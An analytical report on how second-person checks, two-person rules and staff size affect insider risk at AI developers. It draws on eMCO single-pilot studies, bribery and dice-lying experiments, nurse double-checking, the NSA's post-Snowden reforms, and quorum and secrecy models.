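Zon and Roelen could not estimate how well manufacturers' planned systems for monitoring pilots, supporting briefings or handling failures would work, because the manufacturers did not give them details. The A350 experiment used an existing simulator with improvised eMCO procedures, so it tested a lone pilot in something close to today's cockpit. A purpose-built cockpit might do better, but there is little reason to assume so when nobody outside the manufacturers has examined the systems.

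None of Zon and Roelen's scenarios involves a pilot who means harm. Their security scenario covers bombs, hijackers and unruly passengers. Roelen and colleagues mention the Germanwings crash and include suicide among the mental causes of incapacitation, but neither simulator experiment tested anything similar.

This is a serious omission. The Germanwings co-pilot had to wait for the captain to leave, and needed about ten minutes to crash the aircraft. Under eMCO, a pilot would know in advance that they would be alone for up to 150 minutes. If the other pilot slept in the cockpit, as in the A320 experiment, the door would not keep them out, but they would have to wake up before they could intervene. A monitor designed to detect an unresponsive pilot would not catch a malicious one, who could press every switch on time.

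Other kinds of automation might help. Software that looks for illogical commands could flag a descent to 100 feet over the Alps. Some fighter jets have systems that automatically steer them away from the ground, and Roelen and colleagues say that aircraft using eMCO over very high mountains would need one. Such a system would stop a suicidal pilot only if the pilot could not switch it off. However, Airbus's aims for eMCO include preserving the pilot's role and responsibilities, which may rule out a system the pilot cannot switch off.

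### The case for fewer pilots

Airlines have already cut one crew member from the cockpit. Many older airliners carried a flight engineer, who looked after the engines, fuel and other systems, as well as two pilots. Manufacturers then automated much of the engineer's work and designed new jets for two pilots. The main US pilots' union opposed the change on safety grounds, but in 1981 a task force appointed by President Reagan concluded that two people could fly the new aircraft safely and that safety did not justify adding a third. Crews of two became normal, and airline travel has since become much safer, although many other changes contributed.

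The precedent shows that automation can take over a crew member's work, and that pilots' warnings about smaller crews can be wrong. But removing the flight engineer still left two pilots, each able to check the other and take over. Under eMCO, a pilot flying solo would have nobody else awake in the cockpit to check their actions or take over. The 1981 decision is therefore better evidence that automation can reduce workload than that it can replace a colleague's judgement.

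Airbus aims to manage incapacitation and drowsiness, reduce workload, help the pilot deal with failures and make toilet breaks safe, according to Roelen and van Droogenbroeck. Toilet breaks are a significant obstacle because the lone pilot has to stay strapped in, and healthy pilots average a little over two hours between toilet visits, less than the longest planned solo stretch.

The best argument for eMCO may be that having two pilots in the cockpit doesn't guarantee that both are alert. Many survey respondents had fallen asleep on duty or seen a colleague do so, and a planned rest is surely better than an accidental one. In the A320 experiment, the two first officers who completed their rest slept for 99 minutes on average. Afterwards, one was clearly less tired than the captain, but the other was just as tired. Zon and Roelen say that the study can't show whether eMCO would leave pilots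 better rested. They also expect no economic benefit unless regulators let crews work longer hours, which could cancel out some of the extra rest.

Emergency autoland systems for small aircraft are a more encouraging example. Garmin, an avionics company, sells one that can divert the aircraft to a nearby airport and land it if the pilot no longer can. It can start by itself when the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck report that passengers can also start such systems with a button, and that it is unclear how the systems determine that a pilot is unable to fly.

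Autoland is valuable on an aircraft with only one pilot because, if that pilot can't fly, the aircraft may crash without it. It adds less on an airliner, which already has a second pilot who can land. Regulators also accept a higher risk for small aircraft, partly because they carry fewer people. Autoland could still make eMCO safer as a backup, for example if the resting pilot didn't wake up, but it would do little to catch a bad decision by a pilot who was still responding normally.

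EASA has set out to write rules that would allow eMCO while keeping flights at least as safe as they are with today's crews. It wants the rules to cover security threats and mental health as well as incapacitation, so they would have to go further than the study did. EASA appears not to have adopted any such rules by late 2026. European airlines must still have two pilots on duty at the controls of every jet, and of any other aircraft with more than nine passenger seats.

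## How well do second-person checks work?

When an airline pilot collapses, a second pilot can nearly always take over and land. Someone who approves a colleague's request at an AI developer must instead notice when something is wrong and refuse to go along with it. Economists have used laboratory games about bribery and cheating to test whether people refuse, and psychologists and hospital researchers have tested whether they notice. In several of these studies, two people did no better than one, and in some they did worse.

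### Two officials and one bribe

Anti-corruption bodies often recommend the "four-eyes principle", which requires at least two people to approve a decision. Schikora (2011) noted in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* that little theory or evidence supported this advice, and tested it on 192 participants at the University of Munich, who played ten rounds of a bribery game with the same partners.

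In each round, a briber had 12 units of money and could send any amount to an official, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent. The official could refuse the bribe, or keep it and then choose whether to do the briber a favour. The favour cost the official 4 units, earned the briber 16 and cost the public 24. The public's loss fell on either other participants or a donation to Doctors Without Borders. Schikora counted a corrupt deal as successful only if the official did the favour.

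In some sessions one official decided alone, and in others two decided together. The two first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange text messages for a minute. If that didn't produce agreement, the deal did not go ahead, so either official could veto it.

Lone officials completed 25% of the possible corrupt deals, while pairs completed 47% when each official received the full bribe and 42% when they split it. If the officials in a pair had decided independently, pairs should have completed fewer deals than lone officials, because both had to agree. But the official who wanted the deal usually persuaded the other. Pairs disagreed at first in 32% to 39% of cases, and then completed the deal in 73% of those cases with full bribes and 53% with split ones. Only about 12% of the statements in their messages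 mentioned the harm to others.

The lone officials weren't necessarily more honest, though, because a deal also failed if the official kept the bribe and did nothing in return. Pairs and individuals did not differ significantly in how they responded to the bribe itself, only in whether they then did the favour. Pairs seem to have understood better that returning favours would bring further bribes. They also held out for larger bribes. In Schikora's model, pairs completed an estimated 7% to 9% of deals at a bribe of 2 units, against 15% for individuals, but 80% to 89% at a bribe of 9, against 60% to 64%.

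So adding a second official mainly made the pair more likely to deliver what the briber paid for. That is still bad for an employer, since a foreign intelligence service would much rather pay people who deliver. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared China and Germany and also found more corruption when groups decided, both among those offering bribes and among those taking them.

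### What happens when the two can't talk

Anja Bodenschatz and Bernd Irlenbusch got a more encouraging result in *Do two bribe less than one?* (2018). In their experiment, two people on the briber's side had to agree before a bribe was sent, and they could not communicate. The rule made no difference when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Schikora's experiment differed in both who was paired and whether the pair could talk, so comparing the two doesn't show which difference mattered.

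Horten (2018) tried to separate the two in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, a student project at the University of Passau. In the experiment, 177 people played a game in which a bribe worked only if two officials both accepted it. Some pairs could chat for 30 seconds first. Individual officials were about as willing to accept without chatting (50%) as with it (52%), but the share of bribes that both officials accepted was 25% without chatting and 41% with it.

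Without the chat, both officials accepted a quarter of the time, exactly the rate expected if each accepts half the time and decides independently. Talking helped the officials coordinate, and pairs who talked were also more likely to refuse together. The study is small, and the participants played for snacks. The statistical test appears to treat repeated choices by the same people as separate evidence, so the difference between pairs who could chat and pairs who couldn't is less certain than it looks.

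If the result holds, AI developers face a trade-off. An approver who sees only a written request is harder to persuade, but discussion helps people catch honest mistakes, as it did for the A350 crew that had chosen a closed airport.

As a compromise, approvers could record a first decision before discussing a request. The officials in Schikora's study also chose separately first and still changed their minds, but nobody outside the pair was going to ask them why. A developer could have its security team review every request that an approver first refused and then approved.

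### Cheating for a partner

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, asked pairs of people in Germany to roll dice in private for 20 rounds. In each round, Player A rolled first and reported a number. Player B saw that number, rolled a second die and reported the result. If the two reported numbers matched, each player earned that many euros. Otherwise, neither earned anything. Honest pairs would match about 17% of the time.

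The 20 pairs reported matches 81.5% of the time, compared with 55% for 36 people who each played both roles. Half of the B players claimed a match in every round, including all five whose partner had claimed a six every time. Weisel and Shalvi think people took a partner's blatant lying as an invitation to lie too.

Pay made a large difference. When B earned a fixed one euro per round, matches fell to about 42%, lower than for people playing alone. Fixing A's pay instead had nearly the same effect, even though B still decided whether the numbers matched. So people lied less when either partner had nothing to gain. Another 236 people in the United Kingdom showed the same difference between shared and fixed pay.

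An engineer usually earns the same salary whether or not they approve a colleague's request, so the fixed-pay result is probably the more relevant one. It is only partly reassuring, because B players on fixed pay still reported more than twice as many matches as honest reporting would produce, even though all the money from the extra matches went to a stranger.

Later experiments suggest that the 81.5% is unusually high. Leib, Köbis and colleagues combined data from 10,923 people in 34 studies of group lying (*Collaborative Dishonesty*, 2021). Second players reported matches 52% of the time on average across 32 versions of the dice game with shared profits, although some versions included measures meant to reduce lying.

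Leib and colleagues also found that people lied more when their partner did, and that lying increased over the rounds. Groups lied less if the lie hurt a third party. The choice of second person may matter as much as having one. In one of the studies, researchers first sorted participants into rule followers and rule violators. On a scale where 0 is honest and 100 is the most profitable lie, pairs of rule followers scored about 16 and pairs of violators about 41.

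In most of these games B never sees A's die, so B can go along with a lie but can't check A's report. *Can Honesty Oaths, Peer Interaction, or Monitoring Mitigate Lying?* (Beck, Bühren and colleagues, 2020) tested something closer to a real checker. One person rolled a die for money, and another was paid separately to monitor them. Honest players would have earned €2.50 on average. People on their own claimed €3.66, monitored people €3.78, and pairs who reported one result together €4.14.

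The monitor made no measurable difference, despite having no share in the profit. Paying checkers separately does not give them a reason to object. In this kind of experiment the organisers can't see the die, so a monitor who lets a lie pass presumably risks nothing, while one who speaks up faces an awkward conversation. When the researchers asked 100 other students to guess the results, the students expected monitoring to lower the average to €3.21. Managers who introduce such checks may be similarly optimistic. In a preliminary test, pairs who knew each other well claimed more than other pairs, which is a concern for any company where engineers choose a friend as their approver.

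An honesty oath worked better than either kind of second person. Beck (2021) suggests in *Dealing with Opportunism* that monitoring makes people think about consequences, while an oath makes them think about whether the act is right. An oath might deter a student tempted by a few euros, but it is unlikely to deter someone who has already decided to sell model weights.

### When both people miss the problem

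Most requests that need a second look will be honest, and the danger with those is inattention. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita define automation bias in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) as a person's tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. In an experiment described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 students flew a basic flight simulator. Those with an automated aid responded to events much less reliably than those who had only the instruments.

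Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, compared two-person crews with people working alone and found no benefit from the second person. Crews were just as likely to miss a problem that the automation had failed to flag, and just as likely to follow a wrong instruction from the automation when other information contradicted it. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions but no less likely to miss unflagged problems, perhaps because nobody has a reason to start looking without a warning.

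Two engineers who read the same AI-written summary of a code change are in much the same position as those crews. They rely on a single source of information, so if the summary leaves out the harmful line, both will probably miss it.

Making people answer for their work, a common suggestion, had no significant effect on performance when Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested it with professional pilots in a simulator. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, so it may just mean that careful pilots also feel responsible. Some pilots also remembered seeing indications that had never appeared, so an approver's sincere claim to have checked something is weaker evidence than a log showing which files they opened.

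### Two nurses, one dose

Hospitals have used second-person checks on a much larger scale. Many require a second nurse to check high-risk medicines before a patient receives them. Koyama and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to say whether double-checking reduces errors or harm. They rated only three studies as good. One found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no difference, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule.

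An earlier review by Alsulami and colleagues (2012) found only one randomised trial on real wards. In that trial, double-checking cut errors by more than a quarter, from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses, which means two nurses had to check well over 1,000 doses to prevent one error. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad the errors are. A developer might accept that many checks per error prevented for copying model weights, but not for routine code changes.

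Douglass and colleagues (2018) planted errors in a simulated emergency with 43 pairs of nurses. Every pair that double-checked caught a vial containing the wrong drug, compared with 54% of nurses checking alone. Only 33% of double-checking pairs caught a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, compared with 9% of nurses checking alone. The wrong dose was harder to catch because nurses had to redo the calculation, which most pairs didn't do, whereas they could spot the wrong drug by glancing at the label.

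In what hospitals call an independent check, a second nurse redoes the calculation without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse shows the second what to expect. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nearly 300 nurses at an Australian children's hospital and found that almost all the checks were primed. Double-checking had no clear association with fewer errors when hospital policy required it, but errors were less common when nurses double-checked without having to. Perhaps they asked for help when something already seemed wrong, and the second nurse then checked carefully.

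### Sagan's case against adding guards

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in a well-known paper, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), that adding guards at nuclear facilities could make them less secure. The usual reason for adding guards is that the probabilities of independent failures multiply. If two guards each miss one intruder in ten, and their failures are independent, both should miss only one in a hundred. Sagan describes three ways in which adding guards can go wrong.

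The first is common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once. If something fools both guards 5% of the time, the pair will miss at least 5% of intruders however alert each guard is otherwise. The cause can also be a guard. Every extra guard is another potential insider, with a weapon and knowledge of the other defences. (Two of Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards assassinated her in 1984.)

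The second is that each guard relies on the others and makes less effort. Anderson gives this kind of explanation for why the US Air Force mistakenly flew six nuclear warheads across the country, and primed checks in hospitals may be another example.

The third is that people who feel protected take more risks. Suppose an engineer working alone lets through one harmful mistake in 100 changes. The engineer becomes less careful knowing that a reviewer will look, and makes three. If the reviewer catches 60% of them, 1.2 per 100 still get through, which is worse than having no reviewer.

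These faults may be limited to bad checkers, and independent and accountable ones might avoid them. The evidence supports the claim about independence fairly well. When Horten's officials couldn't talk to each other, they behaved almost exactly as the multiplication rule predicts. But colleagues are rarely that separate, since they share training, tools and a manager. Complete outsiders lack the context that Google's teammate reviews rely on.

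The evidence that accountability helps is weaker, because imposing it on pilots made no clear difference. A better reviewer won't necessarily stop the author from becoming careless, and might even make the author more careless unless the company also records the mistakes that reviewers catch and who made them.

Whether an extra person adds to insider risk depends mostly on what that person can do alone. Suppose each employee has a one in 1,000 chance of turning against the company in a given year. Two employees who can each copy the weights alone roughly double the risk. If copying takes both of them and they turn independently, the risk falls to one in a million. But if an employee who turns can persuade the other 50% of the time, the risk rises back to about one in 1,000, the same as with a single employee.

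Half is close to the share of disagreements that ended in corruption among Schikora's officials who split the bribe. Persuading engineers to commit a serious crime would presumably be much harder. Still, the calculation shows that most of the benefit of a two-person rule depends on how easily one person can win over the other. Sagan's argument is best read as a warning about giving more people unilateral access, and a company can add approvers without giving them that access.

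### What an effective checker needs

The checker's independence has the best support of any feature in these studies. The checker should not gain from the act, should form a view before hearing the requester's, and should have a source of information other than the one the requester relied on. A close friend of the requester is a poor choice. A company could assign approvers at random from a pool of qualified people, which would also stop an insider from choosing a lenient one.

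Everyone in the pool of checkers must be qualified, because a checker has to understand the action being checked. The nurses caught the wrong vial far more often than the wrong dose, and an approver who doesn't know what a command does is in a worse position than the nurses were with either error. The need for qualified checkers limits how independent they can be. In a small team working on an unusual part of training, perhaps only two or three people can judge a change, and they probably sit together.

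A checker must be able to stop the act, but that power achieves little by itself. Schikora's officials had an absolute veto and often gave it up after a short conversation. A checker who refuses also needs somewhere to report the matter, and reporting often leaves the checker worse off. *The behavioural foundations of international anti bribery laws* (2026) describes an experiment in which a monitor must pay to report a bribe, and the report has only a 50% chance of getting the briber fined.

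People who are already involved also need a way out. In a second experiment, *Bringing good and bad Whistle-blowers to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) found that whistle-blowing had mixed effects when both sides were punished equally. It even made corrupt relationships more stable, possibly because each side could threaten to expose the other. This problem disappeared when officials who reported were treated more leniently. A developer might offer similar leniency to an employee who comes forward after approving one bad request as a favour and being pressured to approve more.

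Personal accountability is the hardest feature to judge. Telling people they are accountable seems to do little. Feeling responsible may do more, but that feeling is difficult to produce. Naming one approver for each request at least prevents the approver from assuming that somebody else has looked. Checking a sample of past approvals would give approvers a concrete reason to be careful.

### Students, nurses and engineers

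The students in these games played anonymously for small sums and could not lose a job or go to prison. Leib and colleagues report an average lying score of about 47 in laboratories and 13 in field studies, on the same scale from honesty to the most profitable lie. Most of the field studies used the same games outside a university, so they are weak evidence about serious workplace crime. Their lower scores do suggest that laboratory figures overstate how readily people cheat together.

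The dice games may be a better guide to shortcuts than to theft. Two engineers with the same deadline and shares in the same company both gain if a launch goes ahead, much like two players who earn money only if their dice match. Ignoring a skipped safety test might feel to them like helping the team. But if one engineer stole the weights, both engineers' shares would lose value, so the other would have good reason to object.

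Nurses are closer to engineers in other ways. They are professionals, the stakes are real, and they check so often that it becomes routine. Their results probably carry over best to approvers who handle dozens of requests a day. But a nurse can compare the dose with a prescription, while an approver often has no such standard for judging whether a colleague needs access to a dataset. The nurses were also looking for mistakes, which nobody had tried to hide.

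None of these studies involved an insider who spends months learning what an approver tends to overlook, and none reproduced how rare malicious requests would be. The students faced temptation every few minutes, whereas an approver at an AI developer might work for years without seeing a malicious request, and would have little practice at refusing one. A developer could test its own approvers by occasionally submitting fake requests that they should refuse, much as Douglass and colleagues planted the wrong vial.

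## Does a smaller staff raise or lower the risk?

Every check in these studies needs a second person, and a developer that automates much of its work may have fewer people available for that role. This could raise or lower the risk, because a smaller staff contains fewer potential insider threats but also fewer people who could notice an odd action, refuse to approve it or take over from a colleague.

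Suppose each person with privileged access has a one in 1,000 chance of turning against their employer in a given year. An organisation that gives 1,000 people such access should expect about one new insider a year, while one that gives it to 100 should expect about one a decade. In Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds*, Sagan describes insider threats as unlikely on any one day but likely over time. A tenfold reduction is therefore worth having, but one of the other 900 people might have caught the insider.

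### The NSA announces two remedies

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, set out both to cut the number of trusted people and to make the rest work in pairs. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator (someone who runs and maintains computer systems), gave journalists secret documents about the agency's surveillance. In a 2016 audit of the agency's response, the Department of Defense Inspector General put the loss at about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents, taken between August 2012 and May 2013.

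That June, the agency's director, Keith Alexander, told a House committee that the agency had about 1,000 system administrators (The Washington Times, 2013). He said it was considering having fewer of them and pairing up employees before they could open classified documents, according to Nextgov's *NSA Targets Systems Admins to Prevent Snowden-Type Leaks* (2013).

In August 2013, NSA director Keith Alexander told a conference that the agency was cutting its system administrators by about 90%, though "not fast enough". The aim was for fewer people to have access to secrets, according to The Fiscal Times' *NSA Replaces IT Admins with New Computer Codes* (2013). He argued that people were transferring data and securing networks, work that machines would probably do better, according to Nextgov's *NSA Will Replace Potential Snowdens With Computers* (2013).

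Alexander also announced a two-person rule. An administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present, and only a team of two could unlock the server rooms. Schneier's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* quotes a report that the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix, so the change would take time.

The two policies conflict because one reduces the number of administrators and the other requires them to work in pairs. A thousand administrators make 500 pairs, or one for every 30 sites, while a hundred make 50 pairs, or one for every 300. Many sites may rarely need a visit, but the smaller staff would clearly find the pairing rule harder to follow.

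Bruce Schneier, a security expert, saw merit in the NSA's plan to cut 90% of its system administrators but doubted that it was possible. In *Protecting Against Leakers*, he called limiting the number of trusted people the best defence and warned that two-person control can double personnel costs. But in *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins*, Schneier (2013) questioned whether anyone could automate 90% of an administrator's job. He predicted that the agency would still need thousands of administrators, some of whom would become whistleblowers. His doubt about automation was reasonable in 2013 but is much weaker now that AI systems write most of the code at some companies.

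### What the NSA carried out

The agency drew up 40 security measures after the leak, and in June 2015 it told Congress that it had completed 34 of them. The Inspector General's auditors examined seven that concerned privileged access and judged that the agency had carried out two effectively, two partially and three ineffectively.

The two-person rule for data centres was one of the partial successes. The agency was consistent about whom it authorised to enter, but the auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. Unlocked racks weaken the rule because one person could get at the equipment while the other briefly looks away.

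Later inspections found similar problems. The Daily Beast reported in 2018 that the agency had not implemented some of its plans for multi-person access controls, and Defense One (2019) reported that inspectors had again found data centres and equipment rooms without proper two-person controls. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021) contains the same finding, eight years after the leak. The inspectors did not say how many sites fell short, so the rule may have worked well at most of them.

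The agency did worse at reducing the number of people with privileged access. It had not known how many there were, and it no longer had the spreadsheet it had used to track them. In July 2013, it withdrew access from a large group and made them apply to get it back by September. It recorded the reduction as complete that same month. The number of privileged users then rose steadily, and the auditors concluded that the agency had not reduced it effectively. The government redacted the totals, so outsiders can't tell how the final number compares with the one before the leak.

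Much the same happened with data transfer agents, the employees who are allowed to copy files to and from removable media. In early 2014, everyone who wanted this permission had to request it. The agency compared the number of requests with an earlier guess, called the difference a reduction, and then approved more people over the next 12 months.

FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) made the audit sound more favorable on one point, reporting that the agency had reduced its number of system administrators. According to the audit, the agency counted its administrators and removed privileged access from people who didn't need it, which is far less than eliminating 900 jobs. There seems to be no public evidence that the agency came close to the 90% cut.

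The agency called its progress "a good news story" and said that its missions change daily. Those changes probably explain why the numbers slowly rose again, since each new task gives someone a good reason to ask for access. The agency also failed to finish the software meant to monitor privileged users. A developer that expects software to make up for having fewer staff should probably have it working before cutting staff.

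The cut apparently never happened on the planned scale, so the NSA's experience can't settle whether a smaller staff is safer. Simple arithmetic helps show what the answer depends on.

### How many approvers are enough?

Under quorum approval, an action goes ahead only if at least k of n authorised people approve it. In this illustration, each approver has a 0.1% chance of turning malicious in a given year (p = 0.001) and a 5% chance of being unreachable at any moment (q = 0.05), independently of the others. Nobody has measured the real values.

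Under a two-of-ten rule, an attack needs two malicious approvers. Ten people form 45 possible pairs, and the chance that both members of a given pair turn in the same year is one in a million:

$$1-(1-p)^{10}-10p(1-p)^{9} \approx 45p^2 \approx 0.0045\%$$

A lockout happens only if at least nine of the ten approvers are unreachable at once. The chance of that is about two in 100 billion. With only two approvers, both must be available, so the chance of a lockout is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

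| Rule | Chance per year that insiders can act | Chance that a request meets a lockout |
|---|---|---|
| Two of ten | 0.0045% | Practically zero |
| Two of five | 0.001% | 0.003% |
| Two of three | 0.0003% | 0.7% |
| Two of two | 0.0001% | 9.75% |
| Two of two, one with bypass access | 0.1% | 5% |
| Two of two, both with bypass access | 0.2% | 0.25% |

In theory, two-of-two is the safest rule against malice. But a team that needs one approval every working day would be unable to get it about once a fortnight, and its managers would be tempted to give one person bypass access. That person could then act alone, so the risk would rise to 0.1%, about 22 times the two-of-ten figure. Requests would still fail 5% of the time, when the person with bypass access was away, which would be a reason to give the other person bypass access too. The cockpit door's LOCK setting involves a similar trade-off,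 because it keeps out attackers but can also keep out a colleague.

The table also supports a moderate cut in the number of approvers. Going from ten to five reduces the risk of a malicious pair by more than three quarters, and lockouts remain very rare until the number falls to about three.

A small pool of approvers can work if requests are rare. The NSA's deputy director told the House Intelligence Committee (*House Select Intelligence Committee Holds Hearing*) that only 22 people could approve a phone number for searching the agency's database of American call records. They approved fewer than 300 numbers in 2012, or about 14 each. Only seven senior officials could authorise passing on information about Americans. Requests to copy model weights to a new location should be similarly rare, but code changes are far too frequent for seven people to approve.

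### When protection depends on noticing

Most of what employees do needs no approval, so a colleague has to notice that something is wrong. Suppose that each colleague has a 20% chance of noticing an insider (d = 0.2), again independently. With n people, the expected number of undetected insiders per year is

$$n \cdot p \cdot (1-d)^{n-1}$$

| People with access | Expected insiders per year | Chance that no colleague notices | Expected undetected insiders per year |
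|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 1.4% | 0.029% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 13% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.005 | 41% | 0.20% |
| 2 | 0.002 | 80% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 0.001 | 100% | 0.10% |

(The last column expresses the expected number as a percentage, so 0.10% means one undetected insider in 1,000 years.)

As the staff shrinks from 20 people to one, the risk rises about sevenfold and then falls by half. Each departure removes a potential insider, but it also removes a potential witness, which raises the chance that nobody notices by a quarter. Going from 20 people to 19 cuts the number of potential insiders by only 5%, so the risk rises, while going from two to one halves that number, so the risk falls. The risk peaks at a staff of about 1/d, which is five here. One person alone is still more than three times as risky as a staff of 20.

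If each colleague has only a 5% chance of noticing, the risk peaks at about 20 people instead, and cutting the staff from 20 to five lowers it from 0.75% to 0.41%. People who disagree about whether small teams are safer may be disagreeing about how much colleagues notice.

Noticing a warning sign also doesn't help unless the organisation acts on it. Sagan and Matthew Bunn, who edited a book on insider threats, were most struck by "the sheer scale of the red flags", according to CISAC's *Insider threats often ignored*. So d should be the chance that someone notices, speaks up and gets the organisation to act, which could be much lower than the chance of noticing alone.

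The formula fails for large organisations because most administrators never see each other's work. If each of the NSA's 1,000 administrators had a 20% chance of noticing misconduct by any other, an insider would almost certainly be detected, yet the contractor in Hawaii took documents for about nine months.

It might be more realistic to assume that four colleagues see each person's work, whatever the size of the organisation. The risk is then 0.82% for 20 people and 0.20% for five, so the smaller staff carries about a quarter of the risk. The risk also depends on who remains. Four people carry a risk of 0.20% if they work as one team, but 0.40% if each works alone in a different part of the company. A developer that wants fewer people with access would therefore do better to close whole areas of access than to shrink every team.

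### Collusion, shared causes and vetting

The estimates so far assume that approvers turn malicious independently, but insiders can also recruit, and the bribery experiments suggest that some colleagues can be persuaded. If each colleague has a 5% chance of agreeing to help, an insider in a pool of ten has nine people to ask and a 37% chance that at least one would agree. This raises the two-of-ten risk from 0.0045% to about 0.37%, which is higher than the risk from giving one person bypass access. In a pool of two, the insider has only one person to ask, and the risk is about 0.01%.

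However, an insider who asks colleagues to collude risks being reported. If half of those who refuse also report the approach, the risk in the pool of ten falls to about 0.1%. If software assigns an approver at random and the insider gets only one attempt, it falls to about 0.05%. The risk of collusion is therefore lower in a small pool, but good reporting and random assignment remove much of the extra risk in a larger one.

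It is hard to know how common collusion is. In FSI's *Insider threats panel* (2017), a speaker named six well-known American insiders, including Snowden and the CIA's Aldrich Ames, and described only John Walker's case as a conspiracy. Walker sold US Navy secrets to the Soviet Union. Famous cases are a poor sample, but they suggest that insiders more often act alone.

Common-cause failure also weakens the case for a large staff. Suppose one insider in ten finds a method that no colleague can see, such as a gap in the logs that everyone relies on. The risk is then about 0.23% whether the staff numbers 20 or five. The extra 15 people no longer help, because most of the remaining risk comes from insiders whom none of them could catch.

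Researchers disagree about Sagan's warning that extra guards can make a nuclear site less secure. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, asked whether the effects Sagan described were strong enough to cancel the benefit of adding guards to forces of realistic size. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-cause failure. A simulation can show that these mechanisms could matter, but answering Bunn's question requires data from real sites.

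Lockouts can also have shared causes. Ten approvers can all become unreachable if the approval system breaks or the company's network goes down. If that happens 0.1% of the time, the chance of a lockout is 0.1%, not two in 100 billion. Developers with many approvers therefore still need an emergency route, although they have less reason to use it every fortnight.

A small group is easier to vet. Schneier says it costs about $4,000 to qualify someone for a top-secret clearance, so an employer that screens five people instead of 20 could spend $16,000 on each for the same total. But in the original noticing model, where everyone sees everyone, better vetting would have to prevent 86% of insider cases to offset a cut from 20 people to five. That would be difficult because most known insiders become threats after joining. Repeated checks during employment could help more, although announcing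 large job cuts might give people a grievance.

### When each person directs many AI agents

The risk falls for the smallest staffs only because the formula includes the number of insiders but not how much harm each can do. If five people direct AI agents that do the work of 20 people, each may be able to affect four times as much, and one person doing the work of all 20 could affect 20 times as much.

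If harm grows in proportion, each person's reach is 20/n, and the n in the formula cancels out:

$$n \cdot p \cdot (1-d)^{n-1} \cdot \frac{20}{n} = 20p(1-d)^{n-1}$$

The expected yearly harm, as a percentage of the harm that one of the original 20 people could do, is 0.029% for a staff of 20, 0.82% for five and 2% for one. The risk now rises with each reduction in staff. Colleagues may also notice less when each is busy with several agents, which would make the increase steeper.

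This adjustment applies to some harms more than others. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so directing more agents adds little to the risk of theft. Someone who wants to tamper with training or weaken monitoring can do more if their agents work on many projects. A developer can limit an insider's reach by giving agents narrow permissions, so that a person with 20 agents does not automatically hold 20 people's access.

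Some of these effects raise the risk and others lower it, and they suggest different policies for different harms. For protecting the weights, a short access list with perhaps five approvers looks better than a long one. Losing colleagues does more harm in training and monitoring, where people need to see each other's work over time.

### How many people can keep a secret?

Research methods can leak without anyone opening a protected file, so the number of people who know them matters more than the number with access. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled how the chance of exposure grows with the size of a group that shares a secret. Grimes wanted to show that huge hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, would soon have come to light. If N people know the secret and each has a chance r of giving it away in a year, on purpose or by accident, the chance of exposure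 within t years is

$$L = 1 - e^{-t\left(1-(1-r)^{N}\right)}$$

Grimes estimated r from three scandals: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, which Snowden exposed; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and misleading forensic evidence at the FBI. For each, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached 50% by the time the secret came out. The PRISM case gave the lowest rate, about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, a group can keep the chance of exposure below 5% for five years with up to about 2,500 members, for ten years with up to 1,257, or for a century with up to 125.

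The FBI case gave a rate 60 times higher, which lowers the ten-year limit from 1,257 people to about 21. For a developer with 500 people who know a valuable method, the chance of a leak within a year is about 0.2% at the low rate and 11% at the high one, a range too wide to be much use for planning.

The inputs are also doubtful. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only exposed secrets, which probably makes people seem worse at keeping them than they are. Hagen also objects that Grimes counted whole institutions instead of the people who knew. For PRISM, Grimes used the NSA's entire staff of 30,000, deliberately choosing a high number to get a low leak rate. If only 300 people knew, the rate would be 100 times higher. The two problems bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which has the larger effect.

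Hagen relays another criticism, from the philosopher M Dentith, that the people who exposed these secrets had come across wrongdoing and objected to it, and were not conspirators. Hagen partly defends Grimes, because all three worked within the institutions concerned. For an employer, whether they were conspirators matters less than who is in a position to discover the secret.

Grimes's original formula was also wrong for shrinking groups, the case of most interest here. For a group of 5,000 that halves every ten years, it gave a chance of exposure that peaked at 12% after 14 years and then declined. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, pointed out that this is impossible, because a secret can't be restored once it is exposed. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) adds up the risk over time, so the total never falls. The results for groups of constant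 size did not change, and Robbins agrees that large groups are unlikely to keep a secret.

Under the corrected formula, a smaller group slows the growth of the risk but does not undo any leak that has already happened. Cutting staff may not even slow the growth, because former employees still know the company's research methods and so still count toward N. A company can keep N lower by telling fewer people about those methods in the first place.

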